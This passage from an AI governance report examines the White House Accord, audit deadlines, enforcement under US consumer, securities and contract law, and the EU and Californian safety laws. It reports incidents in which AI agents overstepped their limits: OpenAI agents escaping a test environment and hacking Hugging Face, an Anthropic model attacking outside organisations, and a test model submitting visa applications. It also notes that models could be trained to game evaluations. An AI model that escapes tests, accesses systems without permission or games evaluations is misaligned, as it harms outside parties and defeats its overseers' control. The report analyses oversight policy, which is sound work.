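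Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be outside the framework. This is odd on safety grounds, because checking a model before release is more valuable when its developer can't recall it afterward. Nolan notes that the framework therefore leaves out the models that worry Washington most, those of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. But Chinese companies were unlikely to give the NSA their unreleased models anyway, so the omission probably matters more to American developers of open models. They avoid a delay, but some people fear that customers will turn to closed models because the government has in effect approved them.

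Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, objected to the secrecy. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," it wrote. A developer who knew the test questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, which is a good reason to keep the test itself secret. That reason hardly applies to the definition of a covered model or to a list of the companies that have submitted one. Without these, the public can't tell whether the developer of a new model skipped the review.

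Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the framework a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary and burdensome than the Biden administration's approach. The order's clause against mandatory licensing partly addresses this concern, but a company that hopes to sell to the Pentagon may not feel free to refuse. The order also states that it gives nobody a right enforceable against the government, and a developer that officials treated unfairly would have no published criteria to cite.

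Thierer is right only if companies face consequences for refusing the review, and outsiders can't yet tell whether they do. If they do, officials have some of the power of a licensing authority without the usual legal limits. If they don't, Americans for Responsible Innovation has more reason to worry, because a developer can ignore the review and the public may never know. Publishing the framework would partly address both concerns.

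### The four layers of the Accord

Trump and the executives of six companies signed the Accord on 29 September, after a run of incidents in which AI models got into outside systems during tests. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

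The text fills one page, with the signatures on a second. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers that each company should set up:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. The company should also ensure that its models don't hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
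2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company deals with what they find.

The design is fairly conventional, since banks have long managed risk in similar layers. It goes further than the Seoul commitments in two respects. First, the third layer drops the qualification that companies would use outside evaluators only "as appropriate". Second, the promise about hacking describes a result, whereas most of the chemical industry's codes described procedures. If a model breaks into another company's network, then even if the paperwork was good, outsiders can reasonably say the controls failed.

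But the four layers don't include the Seoul text's risk thresholds or its promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. All six of the Accord's signatories had already signed in Seoul, and all except xAI had also signed the White House commitments of 2023. Amazon and Microsoft signed both earlier texts but not the Accord.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The Accord also allows that it "may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), but for now it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump also told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to get into such complex models,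 although outsiders are supposed to do more or less that under the agreement.

The Accord's supporters disagreed about how much it had settled. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called it only "a start" and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta agreed that there would be more to do, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the job as done.

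### Pressure from officials

Two weeks later the administration sounded stricter. Trump had set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and fix any rogue behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described this as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over developers. The task force's leaders also warned that they wouldn't tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility.

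No new rule backed the warning. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October without discussing any laws or regulations. The task force has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle AI. It asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risk, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. Clayton will help run a working group on the Accord, and Emil Michael, a senior defence official, will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and other problems.

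The warning system could become one of the more useful parts of the arrangement. But it would be a private channel between AI companies and officials, unlike the chemical factories' emissions reports, which were public and compulsory. It would do much less for anyone outside the American government, including the foreign owners of systems that a model had disturbed.

Companies may also face an indirect penalty. On 3 December the Justice Department announced guidance for prosecutors who review compliance programmes at companies that develop or use AI. EconoTimes' *Justice Department Sets Corporate Compliance Guidance for Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that officials highlighted independent testing and controls on AI agents. A company that had neglected these might look worse in an investigation. But prosecutors would need some other reason to investigate, since the guidance doesn't make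 it a crime to skip an audit.

### The dates agreed in December

The Accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists the dates that came out of the meeting:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | To form an internal team to monitor model safety |
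| 31 December 2026 | To hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | To announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | To aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

These are much easier to check than most of the Seoul text. On 1 January, anyone can ask the six companies who their auditors are, and a refusal to answer would also be informative.

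The schedule is awkward because companies will hire their auditors a month before they need to have standards for the auditors to check. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as promising "minimum internal standards", which seems to let each company write its own. The companies could still agree on common standards at their regular meetings. Auditors have no deadline to finish, and the board meeting is only a goal.

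### What counts as an audit

A company could meet the December deadline with a very weak audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer that gave a specialist firm wide access to its models, records and staff would have an external auditor, but so would one that hired the consultants who designed its controls and asked them to look at a few of the safer ones. These gaps are real, though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and so has a commercial interest in strict qualifications.

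Her remedies are mostly standard in her profession. Assessors would disclose their commercial ties before starting, use defined criteria, explain their methods and submit to independent reviews of their work. They would also state in their reports what they had left out, so that a customer didn't mistake a test of one safeguard for approval of the whole model. She also wants the demands to match the risk, because smaller developers might not be able to afford an elaborate audit.

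The four layers also don't require the company to show the auditors' findings to the public, its customers or any government. The auditors report to the board committee, and a regulator in Seoul or Brussels might never learn that they had found a serious fault in a model on sale there.

Financial auditing once had comparable weaknesses. American accountants had professional standards and reviewed one another's work for decades, but this didn't prevent the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. After the energy company Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from designing the financial systems of the listed companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms. AI companies could accept similar limits voluntarily, but each would decide how strict its own audit should be, and a company in a hurry would have an obvious reason to choose a lenient one.

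### The argument over self-regulation

*The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the Accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but adds that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

Congress's slow pace gives this view some support. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was elusive and that technological change had made obsolete the proposals in an earlier House report on AI. Companies can change a control within days of an incident, and an imperfect audit this winter may be more useful than a better one that depends on a law Congress might never pass. The argument is weaker if the audit becomes a reason not to pass the law. Sacks's reaction suggests that this could happen, though the Accord leaves room for legislation.

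Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejects self-regulation more completely. Duball quotes him arguing that "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the dynamics of the race are the only way to reduce the risks. In his view, developers make unsafe decisions while the American people bear the consequences. Some of those consequences would also fall on people in other countries, who are not represented in Congress.

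The chemical industry's record on pollution under Responsible Care supports Pascal's proposal. A developer that had to pay for the damage its models did to strangers would have more reason to prevent it. But no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed millions of people, so liability alone gives too little protection against the worst cases. Those cases require checks before release, so the regulation in Pascal's proposal matters more for them than the liability does.

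Microsoft also calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release in *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026), which says that companies and countries are in a race "being run without rules". It wants governments to build on the standards that industry is developing but keep authority over the requirements. Microsoft might benefit if tests slowed down rivals with stronger models. Still, judging by the race models, a common rule can be a good one even if a company requests it out of self-interest.

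### How the design scores

The first deadlines fall at the end of December, so there are no audit results to judge. The scores below are for the design of the two schemes:

| Requirement | Review before release | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Closed models that officials consider advanced and risky, if the developer submits them | Six companies, all American |
| A definite duty | No, because submission is optional | Partly: dates for hiring and planning, but little on quality |
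| Outside checking | Yes, by officials with classified tests, for models that developers submit | Promised, with independence and scope undefined |
| A consequence for breach | None in the order, though refusal may cost goodwill | None announced |
| Durability under pressure | Untested, and a president can revoke the order | Untested |

Outside checking is the clearest improvement on the Seoul commitments. The NSA knows things about cyberattacks that a private evaluator doesn't, and an auditor with proper access could confirm practices that researchers can't see from public documents. The two schemes could also support each other if officials told auditors what they had found, but the Accord doesn't provide for this.

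Durability is a particular concern because American policy on AI has already reversed once. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government, and Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office in January 2025. A later president could end the present review just as quickly. The Accord depends on six competing companies rather than on a presidential order. An auditor finding a serious fault a week before a launch would be a harder test of the Accord than the December deadlines, because the company's own board would decide whether to wait.

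## When a voluntary promise can be enforced under existing law

Nobody has announced a penalty for breaking the White House Accord, but a company that breaks it could still end up in court. American law already prohibits companies from deceiving customers and investors, and a public promise about safety can count as a statement to either. This is probably the best legal argument for voluntary commitments, because it would give a promise some force without a new law. The main American routes are:

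| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove | What they can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | Only the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to them | An order to stop, then fines if the company disobeys it |
| State consumer law | State officials and, in many states, people who lost money | Much the same, with local differences | Injunctions, refunds and, for officials, fines |
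| Securities law | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission | A misleading statement that matters to investors, who usually must also show recklessness and a resulting loss | Damages or fines |
| Contract | The other party | A definite term, a breach and a loss | Damages, occasionally an order to perform |
| Government purchasing | The government, or a whistleblower on its behalf | A knowingly false claim that mattered to the decision to pay | Three times the loss, plus penalties |
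| Negligence | The injured person | A lack of reasonable care that caused the injury | Damages |

### Deceiving customers

Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. The FTC doesn't have to show that a company meant to deceive anyone or that anyone was hurt. Suppose a developer advertises that an outside laboratory tests all its models before release, then sells one that no outsider has tested. The FTC could act as soon as it found out, provided the claim mattered to customers. A hospital choosing a model would presumably care, but many users of a free chatbot might not.

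A first offence usually leads only to an order. The FTC (2023) told the European Commission that a company that breaks an order faces penalties of up to $50,120 per violation, or per day for a continuing one. A single violation that continued all year would cost about $18 million, which a leading developer could easily afford. Penalties grow when the FTC can count each affected customer. Twitter paid $150 million for breaking an earlier order through practices that affected more than 140 million customers, but that was only about a dollar per customer. In the race models, a penalty deters a developer only if it exceeds the gain from cheating.

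The law can also protect customers abroad if important parts of the deception took place in the United States. But a customer in Seoul can't bring the case herself, so she depends on the FTC's priorities. Duball points out that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. The FTC has nevertheless confirmed that it is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

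### Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield

The closest precedent for an enforceable version of the Seoul commitments is Safe Harbor, a data privacy scheme that the European Commission and the American government agreed on in 2000. European law restricted sending people's data to countries that didn't protect it adequately, and the United States had no general privacy law. An American company could join Safe Harbor by publicly promising to follow its privacy principles, such as telling people why it collected their data, and had to renew its certification every year. If it broke the promise, the FTC could treat that as deception.

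The International Trade Administration, the American agency that runs the current version, also says that companies choose whether to join, but that American law makes their public commitment enforceable.

The FTC brought 39 enforcement actions under Safe Harbor, according to the Benton Institute's *Three Companies Agree to Settle FTC Charges*. The first came in 2009, nine years after the scheme began, and more than 4,000 companies were using it by 2015. The Future of Privacy Forum (2013), an American think tank, carried out its own review as calls to revisit the scheme grew. Shortly before the think tank published its findings, the European Commission questioned in a report whether enforcement was sufficient.

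Privacy Shield replaced Safe Harbor in 2016. The FTC settled three cases under it in 2017, five in 2018 and 12 in 2019, according to WilmerHale's *FTC Steps Up Privacy Shield Enforcement Actions* (2019). The European Commission had been asking for more enforcement.

Many of these cases concerned false claims of membership more than how companies treated data. Some companies still claimed to belong after their certification had lapsed, and others had never finished joining. Hunton's *FTC Takes Additional Safe Harbor Related Enforcement Actions* describes an early group of cases in which every defendant had let its membership lapse. Officials can prove this by comparing a company's website with a list of members. In a later group of settlements, the FTC accused all four companies of misrepresenting their participation, but only two of failing to meet the scheme's requirements.

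The FTC eventually brought more substantial cases. It alleged that Flo, a fertility-tracking app, had passed health information to other companies after promising to keep it private. It also accused CafePress, an online retailer, of covering up a major data breach. CafePress had to let an outsider assess its security and give the FTC a version of the assessment that could be made public. This is a stricter outside check than the Accord's audits, which companies can keep confidential.

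### Why the European court struck them down

The EU's Court of Justice struck down Safe Harbor in October 2015 and Privacy Shield in July 2020. After Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance, Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had challenged Facebook's transfers of data to America. In 2015 the court objected that national security took priority over the Safe Harbor principles, so companies had to set their promises aside when American authorities demanded data. Europeans also had no effective way to challenge this in court. In 2020 the court found that American surveillance still went beyond what was strictly necessary, and that the official who heard complaints couldn't bind the intelligence agencies.

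So the court's main objection was to American law, and the FTC stresses that the 2020 ruling did not depend on the commercial principles the agency enforced. Since July 2023, a third scheme has been based on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023), which the EU's legal database lists as in force.

AI companies' promises have the same weakness. OpenAI could make an enforceable promise to a European hospital about how it tests a model, but it couldn't promise what American intelligence agencies would do with early access to that model.

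Safe Harbor also depended on binding European law, which gave companies a reason to join by making it harder to receive data in other ways. Signing the Seoul commitments gives developers no comparable market access, so they have less reason to risk FTC enforcement.

### Investors and Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 made its safety statements matter in a new way. The risk section of its filing runs to 93 pages (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*) and 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 words in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). It also warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims".

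People who buy shares in a public offering can sue the company over a misleading statement in its prospectus without proving that it meant to mislead them. For other statements, such as a blog post about a safety framework, they usually have to show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The State of AI, a commentary site, observes that Anthropic had faced no consequences for being candid but soon would.

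But a long list of warnings mostly protects the company, since investors can't easily complain about a risk that it described to them. One exception is when the company presents a danger as hypothetical after it has already happened. In 2023 an American appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had warned that its users' data might be misused when it knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused it. Anthropic would risk a similar claim if it described misbehaviour by its AI agents as a possibility after finding cases of it.

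Courts are less receptive to claims that a company failed to live up to its ideals. Shareholders sued Hewlett-Packard after its chief executive resigned over breaches of its standards of conduct, but in 2017 an appeals court held that a code of ethics expresses aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone will follow it. An AI company with a vague safety framework would probably make the same argument.

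In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that the company's prospectus has little about the risks to everyone else. Securities law has the same focus on investors. If a developer skips a promised test and beats its rivals to market, its share price may rise, leaving investors with no loss to sue over. People whom the model harms can't sue under securities law unless they also own shares.

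### Contracts and government purchasing

A public pledge is seldom a contract, because the company makes it to nobody in particular and gets nothing definite in return. A customer can make the pledge enforceable by writing it into its contract with the company. For example, a bank could require its AI supplier to complete certain tests before each update, and claim damages if the supplier didn't. The bank's customers usually couldn't sue, though, and the supplier might insist on a low cap on damages.

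The American government has a stronger tool in the False Claims Act. A contractor that knowingly lies about meeting an important requirement can owe the government three times its loss, plus penalties. Whistleblowers can bring the case and keep a share of the money. In 2022 Aerojet Rocketdyne, which makes rocket engines, paid $9 million to settle claims that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements in federal contracts. The former employee who brought the case received $2.6 million.

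Enforcing voluntary promises through government contracts could help with the main problem auditors of AI companies face, that they can't see what happens inside. An employee who knows that a company never ran a promised test would have both the evidence and a financial reason to come forward. But officials would first have to put the promises into the contracts, and a developer could avoid being bound by not selling to the government.

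### A published standard as evidence of care

In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company didn't take reasonable care and that this caused the injury. American courts often allow a company's own rules, or the usual practice in its industry, as evidence of what reasonable care required, but they don't normally treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself.

The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI for negligence among other claims, according to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*. In a case like this, a lawyer could show the jury a developer's published safety policy and ask why the company hadn't followed it. Foreign plaintiffs can also bring claims in American courts. British Columbia is suing OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the company could have prevented a school shooting by warning the police about the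 attacker's use of ChatGPT.

A well-known American case from 1932 shows that meeting an industry's usual standard isn't always a defence. Two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm they could have avoided with working radios to receive the forecasts. Most tugs didn't carry them, but the appeals court still held the owner liable, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

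Negligence law is also the only route that might extend the Seoul commitments to companies that never signed them. If a dozen developers test their models for biological risks before release, a developer that doesn't may look careless in court. But a victim would still have to show that the failure to test caused the harm. This would be difficult after a biological attack, since the attacker chose to act and might have got similar help from another model.

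### Two cases against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. On 29 September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California court. LASST sued on its own behalf, although Duball calls the case a class action, and it isn't asking for damages. It wants the court to forbid OpenAI from accessing computer systems without permission, either directly or through its agents (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

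LASST alleges that about 700 agents took part, during hacking tests that OpenAI ran without its usual filters against dangerous cyber activity. According to the alleged timeline in Bot Mutiny, OpenAI took offline a system that the agents had compromised on 5 July, resumed the tests two days later, and the agents attacked Hugging Face on 10 and 11 July. LASST also cites a new Californian law that stops a company from using its AI's autonomy as a defence.

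Hugging Face, the obvious plaintiff, isn't part of the case, so LASST has to show that it was itself injured. It argues that its staff diverted dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy.

OpenAI called the breach a serious incident but said the lawsuit was "completely without merit". No ruling had been reported by early December. Even if LASST wins, the case won't show that courts can enforce voluntary commitments, because it rests on an anti-hacking law that applies whatever OpenAI promised.

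Florida's lawsuit is a better test. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of deceiving consumers by presenting ChatGPT as safe. It seeks penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which includes conduct the company should have known was deceptive. The maximum would be $1 million if a court counted a hundred misleading advertisements as separate violations, or $10 billion if it counted a million users.

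Even a promise with a number in it can be hard to enforce. One allegation in the complaint is that OpenAI pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to a team working on the control of advanced AI but gave it only 1 to 2 per cent. OpenAI's pledge, as announced in 2023, was narrower. It offered 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years. The company could argue that the two percentages measure different things, or that few people chose ChatGPT because of the pledge.

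In September, Florida also asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The attorney general argued that OpenAI could not properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*). If the court agreed, an ordinary consumer law would produce something close to the pause that companies promised in Seoul, which would be an extraordinary use of such a law. No ruling had been reported by early December.

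### Reasons to promise less

A company that promises to do something "as appropriate", as the Seoul signatories did, has an easy defence. Anthropic maintains a page on how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments, and it would be very difficult to prove that a company isn't working towards something. A statement that named each outside tester and dated each test would be much easier to disprove. The British parliamentarians who asked Google for these details were therefore also asking for a more enforceable promise.

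Companies can also change their minds about a promise. A promise about the future is deceptive if the company never meant to keep it, or keeps advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its general promise to pause, so a deception claim over that change would probably fail. Companies have less freedom to change their promises under privacy law. In 2004 the FTC acted against Gateway Learning, which had changed its privacy policy and applied the new version to data it had collected under the old one. Anthropic's customers hadn't given it anything similar in return for the promise to pause.

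Enforcement also tends to come late. The FTC can act on a deceptive claim before anyone is hurt, but it first has to learn that the claim is false, and companies rarely publish evidence of tests they skipped. More than two months after the Hugging Face breach, LASST sued to prevent another one. Suing afterward makes sense for harm that may happen again, but not for a catastrophe that has to be prevented the first time.

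If the law punishes false promises but not silence, a cautious lawyer will advise a company to promise less. There is little evidence yet that AI companies are promising less because they fear lawsuits. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* notes that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it filed to go public. But Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and its new reporting duties created more statements that someone could challenge.

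Companies still have an incentive not to sign, or to withdraw if they have. DeepSeek never signed the Seoul commitments, so a court has no Seoul promise to enforce against it. A signatory worried about future claims can get much of the same protection by openly withdrawing.

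## What binding AI laws add, and where they fall short

A company can avoid liability for a promise by withdrawing it, but a developer that left the Seoul commitments today would probably still need a safety framework. The European Union and California now require one from the largest developers, including those that never signed the commitments. Legislators borrowed much of the content from frameworks that companies had published voluntarily, so the same duty can be compared as a promise and as a law.

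### One duty in three versions

METR proposed safety frameworks in 2023. Its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what such a document might look like under the new laws, and marks each passage as coming from European rules, Californian law or neither. Much of it resembles the voluntary frameworks, including the thresholds, the protection for model weights and the rule that a company goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

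The legal versions are more exact in places. According to extracts that METR collected, the European code of practice requires a company to define measurable levels of risk, including at least one that its model hasn't yet reached. The company therefore has to decide in advance what it would do about a more dangerous model than its current one. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The words "comply with" matter most because they make it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework.

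| | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act and code of practice | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | The 20 companies that signed | Any developer that offers a model with "systemic risk" in the EU, which the law presumes above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ training operations and yearly revenue over $500 million |
| What the company must publish | Its framework, with exemptions for risky or commercially sensitive details | Under the code, a summary of its framework where this helps to reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full version | Its framework, with similar exemptions, and a report on each new frontier model |
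| Who checks | Nobody in particular | The AI Office, part of the European Commission | The state's attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | None | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |

Training operations are the calculations used to build a model, and legislators use their number as a rough measure of how capable the model will be.

The laws can be less strict than the voluntary commitments. The Seoul signatories promised to publish a framework, while a developer in Europe may have to publish only a summary. Maximum fines also differ greatly between Europe and California. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $165 billion, so Europe's maximum of 3 per cent would have been almost $5 billion, while California's maximum of $1 million was about three minutes' revenue. Europe's maximum might exceed what a developer could expect to gain by breaking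 the law, but California's almost certainly wouldn't for a single violation. However, being found to have broken a safety law could hurt a company's reputation more than the fine hurts its finances.

### How the European system works

The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, but developers got two more years to comply for models that were already on the market. The Act's wording is general. For example, it requires developers to "assess and mitigate" risks without specifying how many tests are enough.

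The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains in more detail how developers can comply with the Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Independent experts drafted it with advice from companies, academics and campaigners, and the Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission then accepted it as an adequate way for developers to show that they are complying.

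Signing the European code is optional. If a company signs, the AI Office mainly checks whether it is following the code. A company that refuses must show in some other way that it meets the same legal duty, and it can expect more questions because the regulator knows less about its methods. It still has all its obligations under the Act, whereas DeepSeek had none under the Seoul text once it decided not to sign.

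Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote in July 2025 that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. If the code did go far beyond the Act, Meta had a sensible reason not to sign, since it could comply with the law without accepting extra duties. Meta must still assess and reduce the risks of any model it offers in Europe that the Act classes as having systemic risk.

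xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. It objected to other parts of the code, especially those on copyright, as harmful to innovation. It must therefore demonstrate in its own way that it meets the Act's requirements on copyright and transparency. This was a curious choice for a company that had missed its own deadline for a safety framework, and it suggests that the safety chapter wasn't the part developers found hardest to accept.

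Because the Act sets the duty and the code contains the technical details, experts can revise the details without reopening the law. The Montreal Protocol's adjustable schedules worked in a similar way. But the code still leaves each company to define its own risk levels and to make the first judgement about whether a risk is acceptable. The AI Office can challenge that judgement, which nobody could do under the Seoul commitments, but only if it notices the problem.

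### Inspectors with a right of entry

For the first year, the AI Office could ask developers to cooperate but couldn't punish them. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The procedure is in the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which took effect eight days later. Inspectors can demand a model's weights, its source code and access to the computers that run it. They can have any access that the developer's own employees have, and more if they need it. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the inspectors were doing. This is useful because a company that could watch the tests might train its next model to pass them.

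The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When it judges their independence, it must consider whether they have had a contract with the developer or another developer in at least the previous twelve months. The White House Accord does not define independence for its auditors.

In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the European market even before it opens formal proceedings. It must have made a preliminary finding that the developer has broken the Act, and there must be a risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects. None of the voluntary schemes gives an outsider this power. But developers don't need a licence to release a model in Europe, so the Commission would have to spot the danger and act before the launch, or try to withdraw a model that people were already using.

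### The first enforcement cases

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in Europe, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. The requests showed that the office now expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports more than 30 recipients and dates the requests about a week later.

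During the summer, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and one of Anthropic's models attacked three outside organisations during tests. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. Constantin (2026), citing Euronews, reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests. This allows a small but direct comparison of the two approaches, since voluntary cooperation produced some of the evidence and the regulator needed legal powers to ask for the rest. A company that ignores such a request, or answers it misleadingly, can be fined for that alone.

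Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, said the office was asking about security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether companies test models in environments the models can't escape. On 9 October, the office's panel of 60 independent experts held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

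By early December, the Commission had not fined anyone under these rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the office had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The cases may depend on the Act's exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so several lawyers doubt that the Act applies. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. The Commission's guidelines support that argument, because they treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and require developers to assess its risks continuously from then on. METR quotes both passages in its example framework.

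The two positions are hard to reconcile. If a developer must manage a model's risks from the start of training, it seems odd that the developer could legally let the model attack strangers during a test. But guidelines can't override an exemption in the Act itself, and a court might decide that a developer is responsible for its tests only once it offers the tested model in Europe. If the lawyers are right, Europe's law has much the same gap as the Council of Europe convention, and the gap covers testing, where frontier models have already caused trouble.

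The law also did little to uncover the Hugging Face breach. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The AI Office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and businesses that build products on other companies' models. It might now learn of incidents sooner, though a whistleblower would need to know about an incident and be willing to risk their job.

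### What Europe postponed

Binding rules can also weaken under pressure. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes in the text. The package delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and similar rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Industry had asked for more time, and the technical standards weren't ready.

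The EU didn't postpone enforcement against the developers of general-purpose models, so the duty to manage severe risks survived. The amendment still shows that laws are durable only to a degree. But the EU had to pass a new regulation to change the date, with a public text and votes by elected politicians, while Anthropic needed only its board's approval to drop its promise to pause.

### California and New York

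California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Besides publishing a framework, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Large developers also send the office summaries of risks from models they use internally, which the public seldom hears about. The law protects employees who report serious dangers and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

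Under SB 53, a large developer still writes its own framework. It can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, which is close to what the Seoul commitments allowed. The law makes a company's promises enforceable but doesn't require stronger ones, so a cautious company has a reason to make its promises vague.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had caught xAI's missed deadline, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The group argued that because OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, the company's own framework required safeguards against the model acting on harmful goals of its own, and that OpenAI hadn't applied them. OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required those safeguards only for models that could also act independently over long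 periods. The Midas Project couldn't take the dispute to court because only the attorney general can enforce the law, and a judge hearing such a case would have to interpret a rule that the defendant had written.

New York's version, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee them. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

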